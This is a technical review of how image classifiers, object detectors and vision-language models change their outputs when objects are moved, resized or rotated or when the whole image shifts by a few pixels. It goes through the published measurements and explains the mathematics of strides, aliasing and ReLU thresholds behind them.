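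They excluded photographs in which the moved object would overlap another labelled object or had no room to move by 40 per cent. That left 1,355 photographs for the displacement test, about 27 per cent of the total. They tested Faster R-CNN, the mid-sized YOLO26M and three detectors derived from DETR (Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE), and ignored detections with a confidence score below 0.25.

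Their main score compares accuracy after the change with accuracy before it. Let P₀ be the AP50 on the unaltered photographs and P(s) the AP50 after a change of size s. The score is the area under the curve of P(s), divided by the area there would be if accuracy had stayed at P₀:

R = Σ ½ [P(sᵢ) + P(sᵢ₊₁)] (sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ) / [P₀ (sₙ − s₁)].

A score of 1.0 means no loss on average. Suppose a detector has an AP50 of 80 on the originals, and 78, 76, 76 and 72 after displacements of 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent. The three strips under the curve have areas of 385, 760 and 1,480, which add up to 2,625. Without any loss the area would be 80 × 35 = 2,800, so the score R is 0.94. The strip between 20 and 40 per cent has more than half the weight, so the score depends mainly on large moves.

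These are the averages over the five detectors, counting only the changed object:

| Change | Score (range over detectors) | Missed detections | False detections | All detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 0.94 (0.89 to 1.02) | +16.4% | −19.8% | −9.3% |
| Shrinking | 0.81 (0.77 to 0.83) | +106.2% | −17.9% | −18.9% |
| Enlarging | 1.05 (1.02 to 1.06) | −8.5% | +4.7% | +4.6% |
| Rotation | 0.57 (0.51 to 0.62) | +93.5% | +6.1% | −30.2% |

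The paper's summary gives the change in misses for displacement as −16.4 per cent. This must be a misprint, because it lies outside the range printed beside it. The figures for the individual detectors are +8.9 (Deformable DETR), +20.7 (D-FINE), +40.7 (Faster R-CNN), +12.0 (RF-DETR) and −0.2 (YOLO26M), and their mean is +16.4.

Displacement did much less harm than rotation or shrinking, and it is the only one of the four changes that leaves the object's own pixels unchanged. Shrinking destroys detail, and a cow rotated 90 degrees looks different from almost any cow in the training photographs. The percentages are relative, so if a detector originally missed 10 of every 100 objects, a rise of 16.4 per cent would mean fewer than two more misses.

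Newer detectors did not always have smaller rises in misses. YOLO26M had a smaller rise than the older Faster R-CNN, but among the other three, Deformable DETR, published in 2021, had a smaller rise than D-FINE, from 2024. Relative figures also make accurate detectors look worse, because two extra misses are a 10 per cent rise for a detector that used to miss 20 objects, but a 20 per cent rise for one that used to miss 10.

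The choice of steps may have made the test easier for some detectors. Many COCO photographs are 640 pixels wide, so horizontal moves of 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent are 32, 64, 128 and 256 pixels, all multiples of 32. If a detector processes the photograph at its original size and has strides of 8, 16 and 32, the moved object keeps the same alignment with the sampling grid, so the stride should not make detection worse. A detector that first enlarges the photograph would not have this advantage. Moves of 33 or 37 pixels would be a fairer test.

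Zlotnikov and colleagues also counted misses among all the labelled objects in each photograph, including the moved one. These rose by 3.7 per cent on average after a displacement. YOLO26M missed the moved object no more often than before, but its misses over all objects rose by 2.5 per cent, so the extra misses must have been of objects that had not been moved. This looks like a weak form of the elephant's long-range effect in a detector from 2026, although the inpainted hole could have caused it as easily as the object's new position.

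The researchers attribute most of the misses to detectors producing no usable box, which they call prediction suppression. Lowering the score cut-off would not recover these objects, as it would if they had good boxes with low scores. After shrinking, the share of objects with a sufficiently overlapping box scoring at least 0.01 fell by 7.7 per cent, while the mean score of the remaining boxes fell by only 1.2 per cent. The corresponding falls were 0.9 and 0.2 per cent for displacement and 1.6 and 1.4 per cent for rotation, so suppression explains the losses from shrinking better than those from rotation.

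### Comparison with the elephant study

The detectors in *ContextShift* mostly missed the displaced object and seldom mislabelled it. The evidence for this is indirect but fairly good. A detector that labels an elephant as a chair makes two errors, a missed elephant and a false chair, so if mislabelling were common, false detections should have risen along with misses. Instead, false detections fell by 2.5 to 28.9 per cent across all five detectors after displacement. These totals could still hide some mislabelling, particularly after rotation, when false detections rose slightly for every detector.

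The two studies agree better than their pictures suggest. The 2018 pictures, with their teddy bears and kites, come from results that Rosenfeld and colleagues had ranked by the number of new class names. Their measurements already suggested that wrong names were the smaller part of the problem.

The experiments also moved objects under different conditions. In 2018, the elephant was in a foreign scene and could cover half a chair, and overlap accounted for most of the detection errors. Zlotnikov and colleagues prevented overlap and kept every object among its usual neighbours. Their result is good evidence that a clearly visible object can usually move to a free spot in its own scene without disappearing from the detector's output, but it provides little evidence about objects half hidden behind something unexpected.

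The 2018 experiment slid a transplanted object across a photograph in steps of a few pixels and compared all the detections at each position. Nobody appears to have published a repeat on current detectors, so it is unknown whether the share of affected positions without overlap, 4.5 per cent in that experiment, would be lower for RF-DETR or YOLO26M. The photographs, outlines and detectors needed for the test are all public.

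### Artefacts of pasting and inpainting

A common objection to all these tests is that the images are fake. *Testing Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems via 3D Reconstruction* (2021) argues that if an image does not look real to a person, a detector's failure on it may not reflect the detector's ability. The paper proposes reconstructing vehicles in three dimensions from real photographs and using the vanishing point to insert them into empty spaces. This should give a car a plausible size and angle, which the elephant lacked, but the car still has to blend in with the photograph.

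Most of the evidence on pasted edges comes from training experiments, such as those of Dwibedi and colleagues with grocery products. In *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018), Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid applied the same method to ordinary classes such as "car" and "chair". They pasted objects at random places, with several kinds of blending and with none. In some runs they also pasted objects of irrelevant classes, so that the network could not rely on the marks of pasting. None of these combinations worked better than training on unaltered photographs. Detection improved when a second network chose places where the surroundings suited the object, even though the blending was still visibly imperfect.

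*Augmentation for small object detection* (2019) also found no benefit from blurring the edges of pasted objects, which lowered AP for small objects from 17.9 to between 17.0 and 17.3 and hardly changed overall AP. For ordinary classes, suitable surroundings seem to matter more than clean edges. This is only weak evidence about the transplant tests, because a network trained on pasted pictures can learn to ignore marks of pasting that were absent from an ordinary detector's training data.

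Mütze and colleagues ran a more direct check. They replaced the real objects with plain ovals and gave Grounding DINO the text "object on the street". It detected 175 of 179 white ovals and 162 of 179 grey ones. When they covered the object with a patch of road copied from elsewhere in the photograph, it detected only 1 of 16 patches, and it detected none of 21 areas where the generator had replaced the object with background. The last two samples are small and the check covers one detector, but Grounding DINO clearly responded to strong contrast with the road and almost never to traces of editing alone. Artefacts should therefore tend to make an inserted object easier to detect, so they are a poor explanation for missed objects. They remain a good candidate for explaining false detections and changes in the detection of nearby objects.

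The elephant had the same outline at every position, yet the detector found it in some places and not in others. This is another reason to doubt that edges explain everything. Edges could only account for the difference in combination with the local background, for example if they stood out more against a pale wall than against a dark bookshelf.

Zlotnikov and colleagues compared five degrees of blending, from raw pasting to heavy smoothing, but only for objects on new backgrounds. The general pattern held, though the size of the losses varied with the blending. Without a similar check for moved objects, it is unclear how much of the drop from 1.0 to 0.94 comes from the new position and how much from the edges and the filled hole. The true effect of moving an object is even smaller than the score suggests if these artefacts hurt detection, and larger if they help, as the ovals did.

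Gairola and colleagues tested models on images that contained no pasted objects. They sorted unedited COCO photographs by whether an object appeared with typical or atypical neighbours. Models scored lower with atypical neighbours, and editing can't explain the difference. The two groups of photographs may differ in other ways, though, such as the object's size or how much of it is hidden. The researchers therefore also generated 5,523 complete scenes, using the same process for typical and atypical combinations. Any general artefact of the generator should affect both groups, and blinded user studies supported the view that artefacts did not cause the gap.

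Generating a whole scene also changes the object, so a dog generated beside a frisbee will not be identical to one generated beside a spoon. Pasting keeps the object's pixels identical but creates an edge that could itself cause failures. A test could reduce this problem by pasting the same cut-out at every position, including one where it looks natural, and repeating the series with several kinds of blending. If the detector failed at the same positions with every kind of blending, the edges would be an unlikely cause.

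## Shifting the whole image by a few pixels

Shifting the whole image doesn't edit the scene, so it leaves no pasted edges or filled holes. Researchers first measured the effect of these shifts on image classifiers, which are easier to score, and then on detectors.

### One-pixel shifts and classifiers

Several early reports showed individual images whose label changed after a tiny shift. In the 2019 version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss measured how typical these examples were, using 1,000 random ImageNet photographs and six convolutional networks. The networks take inputs of 224 × 224 pixels. The researchers made pairs of inputs that differ by one pixel in four ways:

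| Protocol | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | A random square of the photograph, resized to 224 × 224 | The same, with the square moved diagonally by one pixel before resizing |
| Black frame | The photograph, reduced to 100 pixels on its shorter side, at a random place on a black background | The reduced photograph moved by one pixel |
| Inpainted frame | The same, with the black area filled by averaging nearby pixels | The reduced photograph moved by one pixel |
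| Rescale | As for the black frame | The reduced photograph in the same place but one pixel larger |

The two images in a pair look identical to a person. For each pair, Azulay and Weiss recorded whether the network's top label changed and how much the probability of the original top label changed. The second measure helps rule out the trivial explanation that labels changed only where two classes were almost tied.

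The highest rates of label change approached 30 per cent. These are the percentages for five of the networks under two of the protocols. Keras and PyTorch are the software packages that supplied the trained networks:

| Network | Crop | Black frame |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5 | 11 |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2 | 18 |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14 | 29 |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1 | 20 |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8 | 19 |

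With 1,000 images, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points for the lowest rates and 3 for the highest, so the difference between the two copies of ResNet50 is real, even though they share a basic design. The top label's probability changed by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points with the crop protocol and 3 to 9 with the black frame.

Azulay and Weiss raise the objection that the framed images look nothing like the training images. A square photograph reduced to 100 × 100 pixels fills only a fifth of the input, while the training photographs filled all of it. They answer by distinguishing full from partial invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and a shifted copy of it, while a partially invariant system does so only for patterns similar to those it saw in training. The framed images show that the networks lack full invariance, which many people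 had assumed convolution would provide.

Partial invariance would be enough for someone whose pictures resemble the training images. The crop protocol is more relevant to them because it copies the way developers cut out training images. Under this protocol, four of the five networks in the table changed their label on 5 to 7 per cent of images, and the fifth on 14 per cent. The often quoted figure of 30 per cent comes from tests on shrunken photographs placed in a frame. In the crop protocol, the researchers moved the square by one pixel before resizing it, so the network's input didn't always move by exactly one pixel. It moved by half a pixel if the square was 448 pixels wide and by two pixels if it was 112 pixels wide.

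### A measure for detectors

A shift can affect a detector's output in more ways than a classifier's, whose label either changes or stays the same. A detector may return a dozen boxes, some of which may move or change class or score, while others may appear or vanish. Manfredi and Wang considered recording how each labelled object's score changed, but rejected this because it would ignore false detections on the background and errors in box position. This method also misses how objects affect each other, since non-maximum suppression (NMS) may delete one box because another's score has risen.

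They decided to measure how much a detector's average precision (AP) could vary. For a maximum shift of one pixel, they placed each photograph on a slightly larger black canvas in four positions: the original one, one pixel across, one pixel down, and both. This cuts nothing off, and the black border is only a pixel wide, so the images hardly suffer from the objection to Azulay and Weiss's frames. Manfredi and Wang then looked for the combination of versions, one per photograph, that gave the highest AP50, and the combination that gave the lowest. Their measure is the difference:

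ΔAP = AP_best − AP_worst.

The best version of an image depends on the other images, because AP is calculated from a single list of all their detections, ranked by score. A false detection with a score of 0.6 lowers AP more if many correct detections in other images score below 0.6. With four versions of each of COCO's 5,000 validation images, an exact search would have to compare 4^5000 combinations.

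Manfredi and Wang used a greedy search instead. It starts with the unshifted version of every photograph, then goes through the photographs one at a time, trying all four versions of each while holding the others fixed and keeping the one that gives the highest AP50. This takes 4 × 5,000 = 20,000 AP calculations, and a second search for the lowest score takes as many again. Further passes added less than 1 per cent to the gap. A greedy search can miss the true highest and lowest scores but can't go beyond them, so the published AP50 gaps are, if anything, too small.

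They tested RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, a one-stage detector that finds the centres of objects without using anchors. A maximum shift of one pixel gave these AP50 scores on COCO:

| Detector | Unshifted | Worst | Best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 |

These gaps are about as large as the differences between the detectors. RetinaNet's best score equals Faster R-CNN's unshifted score, and CenterNet's best score is higher than RetinaNet's unshifted score. In one published example, shifting the whole image by at most a pixel changes RetinaNet's label for an animal between "elephant" and "cow". The gaps in AP, a stricter measure, are smaller (2.2, 2.9 and 3.4 points), but the search was for extremes of AP50 and may have missed those of AP.

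CenterNet had the largest gap even though it was the only one of the three trained with extensive data augmentation, including random crops. Manfredi and Wang take this to confirm that augmentation isn't enough to make a detector robust to shifts. This is weak evidence, because CenterNet also has a different backbone and replaces NMS with a simpler step that keeps local peaks in a map. Manfredi and Wang themselves suggest that this step may be worse at keeping the best boxes.

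### Why the gap is not an expected loss

RetinaNet's 5.1-point difference in the table comes from a search that picks the best and worst versions separately for each photograph. No camera movement would do that, so the figure does not measure how much a one-pixel shift would lower RetinaNet's score.

Suppose that 1,000 photographs contain one dog each, and that a detector misses each dog in exactly one of the four positions. Each position is the bad one for a quarter of the dogs. The detector then finds 750 dogs when all the photographs are in the same position, and shifting them all by one pixel doesn't change that total. But if we choose the position separately for each photograph, the detector finds all 1,000 dogs with the best choices and none with the worst, a gap of 100 percentage points.

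The real scores fit this pattern, with each detector's unshifted AP50 within 0.3 points of the midpoint between its worst and best scores. Manfredi and Wang likewise describe the unshifted score as an average case, so a random shift should barely lower AP50 on average. A user would instead notice some detections appearing or disappearing when the camera's aim changes by a pixel.

The gap gives a rough idea of how many objects are affected. If 950 of the 1,000 dogs had the same outcome in every position and the other 50 were found only in some, the share of dogs found would vary by at most 5 points. A gap of 5.1 in AP50 is therefore roughly what we would expect if the outcome depended on position for one object in twenty. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because AP also depends on the ranking of scores, and in a photograph with several objects the same shift may make the detector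 find one it had missed and miss one it had found.

### Larger shifts, a denser grid and aerial images

Manfredi and Wang repeated the test with larger shifts, using RetinaNet and a random sample of 100 COCO photographs, on which its unshifted AP50 was 64.2:

| Maximum shift (pixels) | Versions of each photograph | Worst AP50 | Best AP50 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 60.7 | 66.9 | 6.2 |
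| 3 | 16 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 64 | 55.4 | 72.1 | 16.7 |
| 15 | 256 | 53.6 | 75.1 | 21.5 |

The last gap is large, but it doesn't show that a 15-pixel shift does more harm than a one-pixel shift. Each set of versions contains all the smaller sets, so with a perfect search, the gap could never shrink as the maximum shift grows. Choosing the worst of 256 versions will lower the score more than choosing the worst of four, even if large shifts are no more harmful than small ones. The best score also rises by as much as the worst score falls. The small sample is another reason for caution, since a single photograph affects AP much more in a set of 100 than in a set of 5,000.

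Using 256 versions also multiplies the time needed to run the detector. *Zone Evaluation* (2023), which proposes a way to compare a detector's accuracy in different parts of the frame, criticises the measure for this.

Manfredi and Wang then tested whether the problem comes from the coarse grid on which a detector makes its predictions. CenterNet's output map is a quarter of the image's width, so a one-pixel shift can abruptly move an object from one position on the map to the next, as could happen with the cells of the original YOLO. They added two layers that enlarge the map to the full size of the image and retrained the network. The gap in AP50 fell only from 8.1 to 7.6, while AP fell from 34.6 to 33.4, perhaps because the larger map has 16 times as many background positions. The coarse output grid therefore seems to explain little of the problem. The coarse maps inside the network could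 still contribute, because the enlarged map is computed from them.

Another possible cause was photographer's bias. People put objects in the middle of the frame and hold the camera level, so a network can learn to use position as a clue, which would make it sensitive to shifts. Manfredi and Wang therefore also tested aerial images, where nobody frames the objects this way. The detectors were still far from equivariant under one-pixel shifts, so photographer's bias can't be the only cause. It was never a very likely explanation for one-pixel failures, because such a small shift hardly changes an object's position in the frame.

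### Text detectors

Finding text in photographs is a form of object detection in which the boxes surround words. In *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection*, Glitzner, Neudeck and Härtinger (2022) adapted Manfredi and Wang's measure to the text detector CRAFT, which they gave a smaller backbone. They scored the detector by the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and produced the shifts by cropping a slightly larger image at successive horizontal positions. They excluded every image in which a crop would have cut off text.

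When images were shifted by up to 16 pixels either way, the best and worst scores differed by 12.91 points on ICDAR 2013 and 21.69 on ICDAR 2015, two standard test sets. The unshifted scores were about 82 and 72. ICDAR 2015 has more text per image, and the text is relatively small. A one-pixel shift could split a word into two detections or produce a detection where there was no text. As with COCO, the gaps in scores are between the best and worst cases, so they do not measure the expected loss.

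Glitzner and colleagues also ran a much simpler experiment. They trained the detector on black images containing one white "×", which appeared only at every fourth pixel position, and then moved the "×" across the image one pixel at a time. The peak response varied between 0.4 and 1.0 in a pattern that repeated every four pixels, whereas an equivariant network would have responded equally strongly everywhere. Context can't explain the variation, because the images contained no scene and no other objects. The network had learned to find the "×" at the positions it had seen and had only partly learned to find it one or two pixels away. Real training images don't have such regular gaps between object positions, so the variation may well be smaller in a detector trained on photographs.

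### Realistic and wrap-around shifts

Many studies use a wrap-around, or cyclic, shift, in which the column of pixels that leaves the image on the right comes back on the left. This simplifies the mathematics because the image keeps the same pixels. When a real camera turns slightly, however, one column leaves the picture and a new column of the scene enters on the other side.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested models with realistic shifts. They resized photographs to 256 × 256 pixels and varied where they cut out a 224 × 224 square. They used 1,000 ImageNet images in which the main object stayed inside every possible square, so a change in a model's label couldn't be caused by the object leaving the picture.

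They also used two measures of stability. Consistency is the chance that a random shift from a given set leaves the output unchanged. Worst-case robustness, which they call adversarial robustness, is the share of images whose output survives every shift in the set. If f(I) is the output for image I, and T(I, Δ) is the image shifted by Δ, then

consistency = average over images and shifts of [f(I) = f(T(I, Δ))],

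worst-case robustness = average over images of the minimum over Δ of [f(I) = f(T(I, Δ))],

where the square brackets are worth 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

Consistency and worst-case robustness can differ a great deal for the same set of predictions. An image has eight neighbours one pixel away, counting diagonals. Suppose that 90 out of 100 images keep their label in all eight positions, and that each of the other ten loses it in just one. Of the 800 shifted images, 790 have the original label, so consistency is 98.75 per cent, but worst-case robustness is only 90 per cent. Consistency is the better guide to how a model will handle one randomly aimed photograph, while worst-case robustness matters more to someone who takes many slightly different pictures and can't accept a single error. Manfredi and Wang's gap is closer to worst-case robustness, since it also depends on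 a search.

The outputs in the study were of two kinds. One was the class label. The other came from using the network's internal representation of the image, a long list of numbers, to retrieve the most similar picture from 1,300 images of the same class. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a one-pixel shift changed the output, either for a random shift or for the most damaging one:

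| Model | Label, random | Label, worst | Retrieved image, random | Retrieved image, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 24.0 | 53.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1 | 5.7 | 13.7 | 34.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6 | 14.6 | 18.0 | 43.0 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| AFC | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10.2 |

OpenCLIP learned from two billion image-text pairs, and DINOv2 from a very large collection of unlabelled images. The right-hand column shows that the most damaging one-pixel shift changes the retrieved image in 43.0 per cent of cases for OpenCLIP and 37.6 per cent for DINOv2. People often quote the study as showing that a one-pixel shift affects about 40 per cent of images in these models, but that figure applies only to retrieval after the worst shift. If the photograph shows a golf ball, all 1,300 candidates show golf balls too, and many may be almost equally similar to it, so a slight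 change in the representation is enough to put a different one first. This matters to people who build search engines or other systems on the representation, but it doesn't mean that the model stops recognising golf balls. The worst one-pixel shift changes DINOv2's label on 6.6 per cent of images, and a random one does so 2.4 per cent of the time.

ResNet50's label changed after 5.5 per cent of random shifts, close to the 6.1 per cent that Azulay and Weiss found for the PyTorch version with their crop protocol. The older result holds up with different images and a slightly different method. DINOv2's label changed less than half as often, so there has been progress. OpenCLIP's label changed at least as often as ResNet50's, but the two are hard to compare because OpenCLIP's label came from its nearest neighbours rather than a trained classifier.

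AFC is a convolutional network designed to give exactly the same output after any wrap-around shift, and it does. With realistic shifts it was still the steadiest model in the table, but it was no longer perfectly stable. Shifman and Weiss conclude that a guarantee for wrap-around shifts doesn't cover the shifts that cameras produce. Some change may be unavoidable, since the new column of pixels adds information, but that column makes up less than half a per cent of the picture and hardly justifies changing the label of a golf ball.

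The effect of larger shifts also depends on how it is measured. When the maximum shift rose from one pixel to nine, the number of possible shifts rose from 8 to 360. The share of images on which at least one shift changed DINOv2's label rose from 6.6 to 15.8 per cent, but the chance that a random shift changed the label rose only from 2.4 to 4.1 per cent. Most of the apparent deterioration comes from having more possible shifts, any of which might change the label.

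*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports how wrap-around shifts affect XCiT-Nano, a small transformer. A random shift by a whole number of pixels changed the model's predicted label on 16.3 per cent of images. Accuracy fell from 70.4 per cent on unshifted images to 50.9 per cent when the worst shift was chosen for each image. Real cameras also move by fractions of a pixel, but half-pixel shifts changed the predicted label only slightly more often, on 18.0 per cent of images.

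### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in text. Most use a transformer that first cuts the image into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, as *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) explains. A shift of a few pixels changes which details fall across the border between two patches. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats this as a different source of instability from the strides of convolutional networks.

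*How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) directly tests the effect of shifts on DeepSeek-OCR, which reads text from images using patches 16 pixels wide. The researchers moved pages of text across the width and height of one patch in steps of two pixels. When a page held little text, the model made few errors at any position. When the text was dense, whether the model could read it depended on how it lined up with the patches. The text detector also had its larger gap on the images with smaller text. Both results suggest that shifts do most harm when the details are small compared with the grid.

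In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld and colleagues tested how shifting an image affects answers to ordinary questions about it. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, was asked whether an image contained two monarch butterflies. It answered "yes" for the original image and "no" after a shift of two pixels. For the main test, they moved each image left and right by 4, 8, 12 and 16 pixels, producing eight shifted versions. The shifts wrapped around, so a strip up to 16 pixels wide moved from one side of the image to the other.

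GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were tested on 560 images from NaturalBench, a set of simple questions that are hard to answer without looking at the picture. At least one of eight shifts of a few pixels changed the answer on 19 per cent of images for GPT-4o and 17 per cent for Gemini. Across all the shifted images, the answer changed 8 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 7 per cent for Gemini. If GPT-4o's changes had been spread at random, they would have affected about half of the images (1 − 0.92⁸ = 0.49). They affected only 19 per cent, so the changes were concentrated on a minority of images.

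The open models gave similar results on the full set of 7,600 questions. At least one shift changed the answer on 11 per cent of images for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the most stable model, and on 24 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the least stable. On another test set, at least one shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer to 31 per cent of counting questions and 31 per cent of questions about text, but only 14 per cent of questions about the whole scene.

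Many of the unstable answers were probably close to guesses. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79 per cent of the NaturalBench questions correctly. Its answer stayed the same under all the changes to the image, which included rotations and rescaling as well as shifts, on 71 per cent of the questions, and 88 per cent of those stable answers were correct. Its accuracy on the unstable questions was therefore about 56 per cent, little better than chance when there are two possible answers. So a changed answer often replaces one guess with another, and reflects the model's existing uncertainty more than a loss of knowledge caused by the shift.

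Some of GPT-4o's 8 per cent may have nothing to do with the shift. The figure was the same for shifts, padding, rescaling and even 30-degree rotations. One would expect a 30-degree rotation to have a larger effect than a four-pixel shift, as it did for most of the open models. Commercial services can give different answers to identical requests, even with random sampling switched off, and the published results don't include a control in which the unaltered image was sent several times.

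GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now old, and the studies of 2026 models measure related kinds of instability instead of shifts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in families of four. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly every time over repeated tries. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The questions in a family differ in wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). The exam is therefore good evidence that the newest models still interpret images inconsistently, but not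 that moving the same picture by a pixel would change their answers.

*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer, because it makes slight changes to a single image. The study made photographs and diagrams from physics questions slightly lighter or darker, with 15 random variations for each question. At least one variation changed the answer on 9.6 per cent of questions for GPT-5.5 and 21.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, although both models answered more than 90 per cent of the original questions correctly. These are worst-case figures over 15 tries, so the rate for a single variation must be lower. The study also changed brightness rather than position, so every detail stayed in the same patch.

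Jung and colleagues rotated medical images by 1.5 to 4 degrees, the only test in that study that moves the content of the image. Turning an image by two degrees moves a point 300 pixels from the centre by about 10 pixels, so in most of the image it affects the patches much as a small shift would. At least one of these rotations changed Qwen3-VL-8B's answer on 57 per cent of images and Gemma-3-12B's on 63 per cent. However, both are small open models from 2025, and their answers were also far less consistent than those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 when only the brightness changed.

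## Why a shift or a neighbouring object changes the output

A one-pixel shift can change a network's output because most networks skip positions as they shrink their feature maps. Adding a neighbouring object can also change the output, because the features that describe an object depend partly on pixels outside it. Mathematics explains much of the effect of shifts. For neighbouring objects, the network's design shows which pixels can affect an output, but only experiments can show how much they do.

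### Convolution with and without stride

Write r(x) for the response of one filter at position x of its map. With a stride of 1 in every layer, moving the image by δ turns the map into r(x − δ). The sum over all positions, and therefore the average that many classifiers use, stays the same:

Σₓ r(x − δ) = Σₓ r(x).

Apart from effects at the image border, this proof holds for any picture, however unlike the training images. Azulay and Weiss also tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images. A network without strides was completely invariant, even for shrunken, framed pictures of a size it had never seen in training. Its accuracy was about 80 per cent, similar to the same kind of network with strides. This is strong evidence that strides cause the problem, but removing them takes much more computation for large images. If the total stride is 32, a network without strides needs 32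 × 32 = 1,024 times as many positions in its last map.

Now suppose that a filter detects a dog's eye, and responds only when the eye is exactly at the centre of its receptive field. With a stride of 2, the layer keeps only the even positions:

| Eye at position | Response at positions 0 to 7 | Response with stride 2 | Sum with stride 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

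A one-pixel shift removes the response. The map now looks the same as the map of an image without an eye, so later layers can't recover the response from it.

Real filters are rarely this exact, but the problem also affects max-pooling, a common way to shrink a map by keeping the largest value in each small window. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives the example of the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. With windows of two values and a stride of 2, max-pooling gives 0 1 0 1. If the row moves by one place, it gives 1 1 1 1, so the average doubles. The stride causes this change. Taking the maximum at every position gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 (treating the row as a loop), but a stride of 2 keeps only every other value, and the shift changes which ones it keeps.

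Each further stride weakens the guarantee. Zhang found that a VGG network with five pooling layers was perfectly equivariant up to the first one. After it, equivariance held only for shifts that were a multiple of 2 pixels, and each later pooling layer doubled that number. With a total stride of s, only one in s² shifts is a multiple of s both horizontally and vertically. For Faster R-CNN's stride of 16, that is 1 in 256. Azulay and Weiss put the total stride of InceptionResNetV2, one of their classifiers, at 60, which gives 1 in 3,600.

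These fractions measure how often the design guarantees an unchanged output. They are not failure rates, because most one-pixel shifts don't change the label even though none is guaranteed not to. To find where stability is lost, Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers in three networks. A one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5 per cent of the time for classifiers trained on early layers, and more often for those trained on deeper layers.

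### The sampling theorem

A network can still detect the eye when it uses a stride. Suppose the filter responds with 1 at the eye's exact position, ½ one place to either side, and 0 elsewhere. A stride of 2 keeps every second response, so it records either a single 1 or two halves, and the sum is 1 in both cases.

Under the Shannon-Nyquist sampling theorem, samples capture a signal completely if the sampling frequency is at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. For a stride of s, the map must therefore contain no variation that repeats more often than once every 2s positions. A response at a single position breaks this rule because a sharp spike contains every frequency.

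Azulay and Weiss build on work from 1992 by Eero Simoncelli and colleagues, who introduced the term "shiftable". A map is shiftable if interpolation between the samples gives the response at every position:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ).

Here the xᵢ are the positions that the stride keeps, and B is a fixed curve that spreads each sample over its surroundings. The average of a shiftable map is invariant, and the proof takes three lines:

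Σₓ r(x) = Σₓ Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

= Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ)

= K Σᵢ r(xᵢ).

The first line inserts the definition, the second changes the order of the sums, and the third follows because the curve B has the same total, K, around every sample. A shift doesn't change the sum on the left, as we saw for a stride of 1, so it can't change the sum of the samples either.

This protects a classifier better than a detector, because the proof concerns the sum over a whole map and a detector scores each position separately. The broader eye filter has a peak response of 1 at one alignment and ½ at the next, so a detector with a cut-off of 0.6 would find the eye at the first alignment and miss it at the second. The peak response of the text detector that Glitzner and colleagues trained on white crosses rose and fell similarly, every four pixels. A detector could learn to restore the peak by combining neighbouring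 samples, since a shiftable map has lost no information, but its design doesn't guarantee that it will.

### How a threshold undoes blurring

Blurring a map removes its fast ripples, so it seems enough to blur before every stride. In a purely linear network it would be. But networks also need nonlinear steps, usually the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero after the layer has added or subtracted a learned number called the bias. Azulay and Weiss show the effect on two copies of a signal that are one place apart. They blur each with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, keep every second value, and apply a ReLU with a threshold of 5:

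| Step | First copy | Its sum | Second copy | Its sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before blurring | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| After blurring | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| Every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| Threshold of 5 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |

(The published table has a 6 in the last row, although subtracting the threshold from 6 leaves 1. The conclusion is the same either way.)

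Blurring works up to the third row, where both sums are 8. The threshold then sets the first copy to zero and leaves part of the second. The reason is easier to see if we apply the threshold before sampling, which gives the same result because the threshold treats each value separately. The blurred signal 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 becomes 0 0 0 1 0 0 0. The smooth bump is a spike again, so whether sampling with a stride of 2 picks it up depends on its position.

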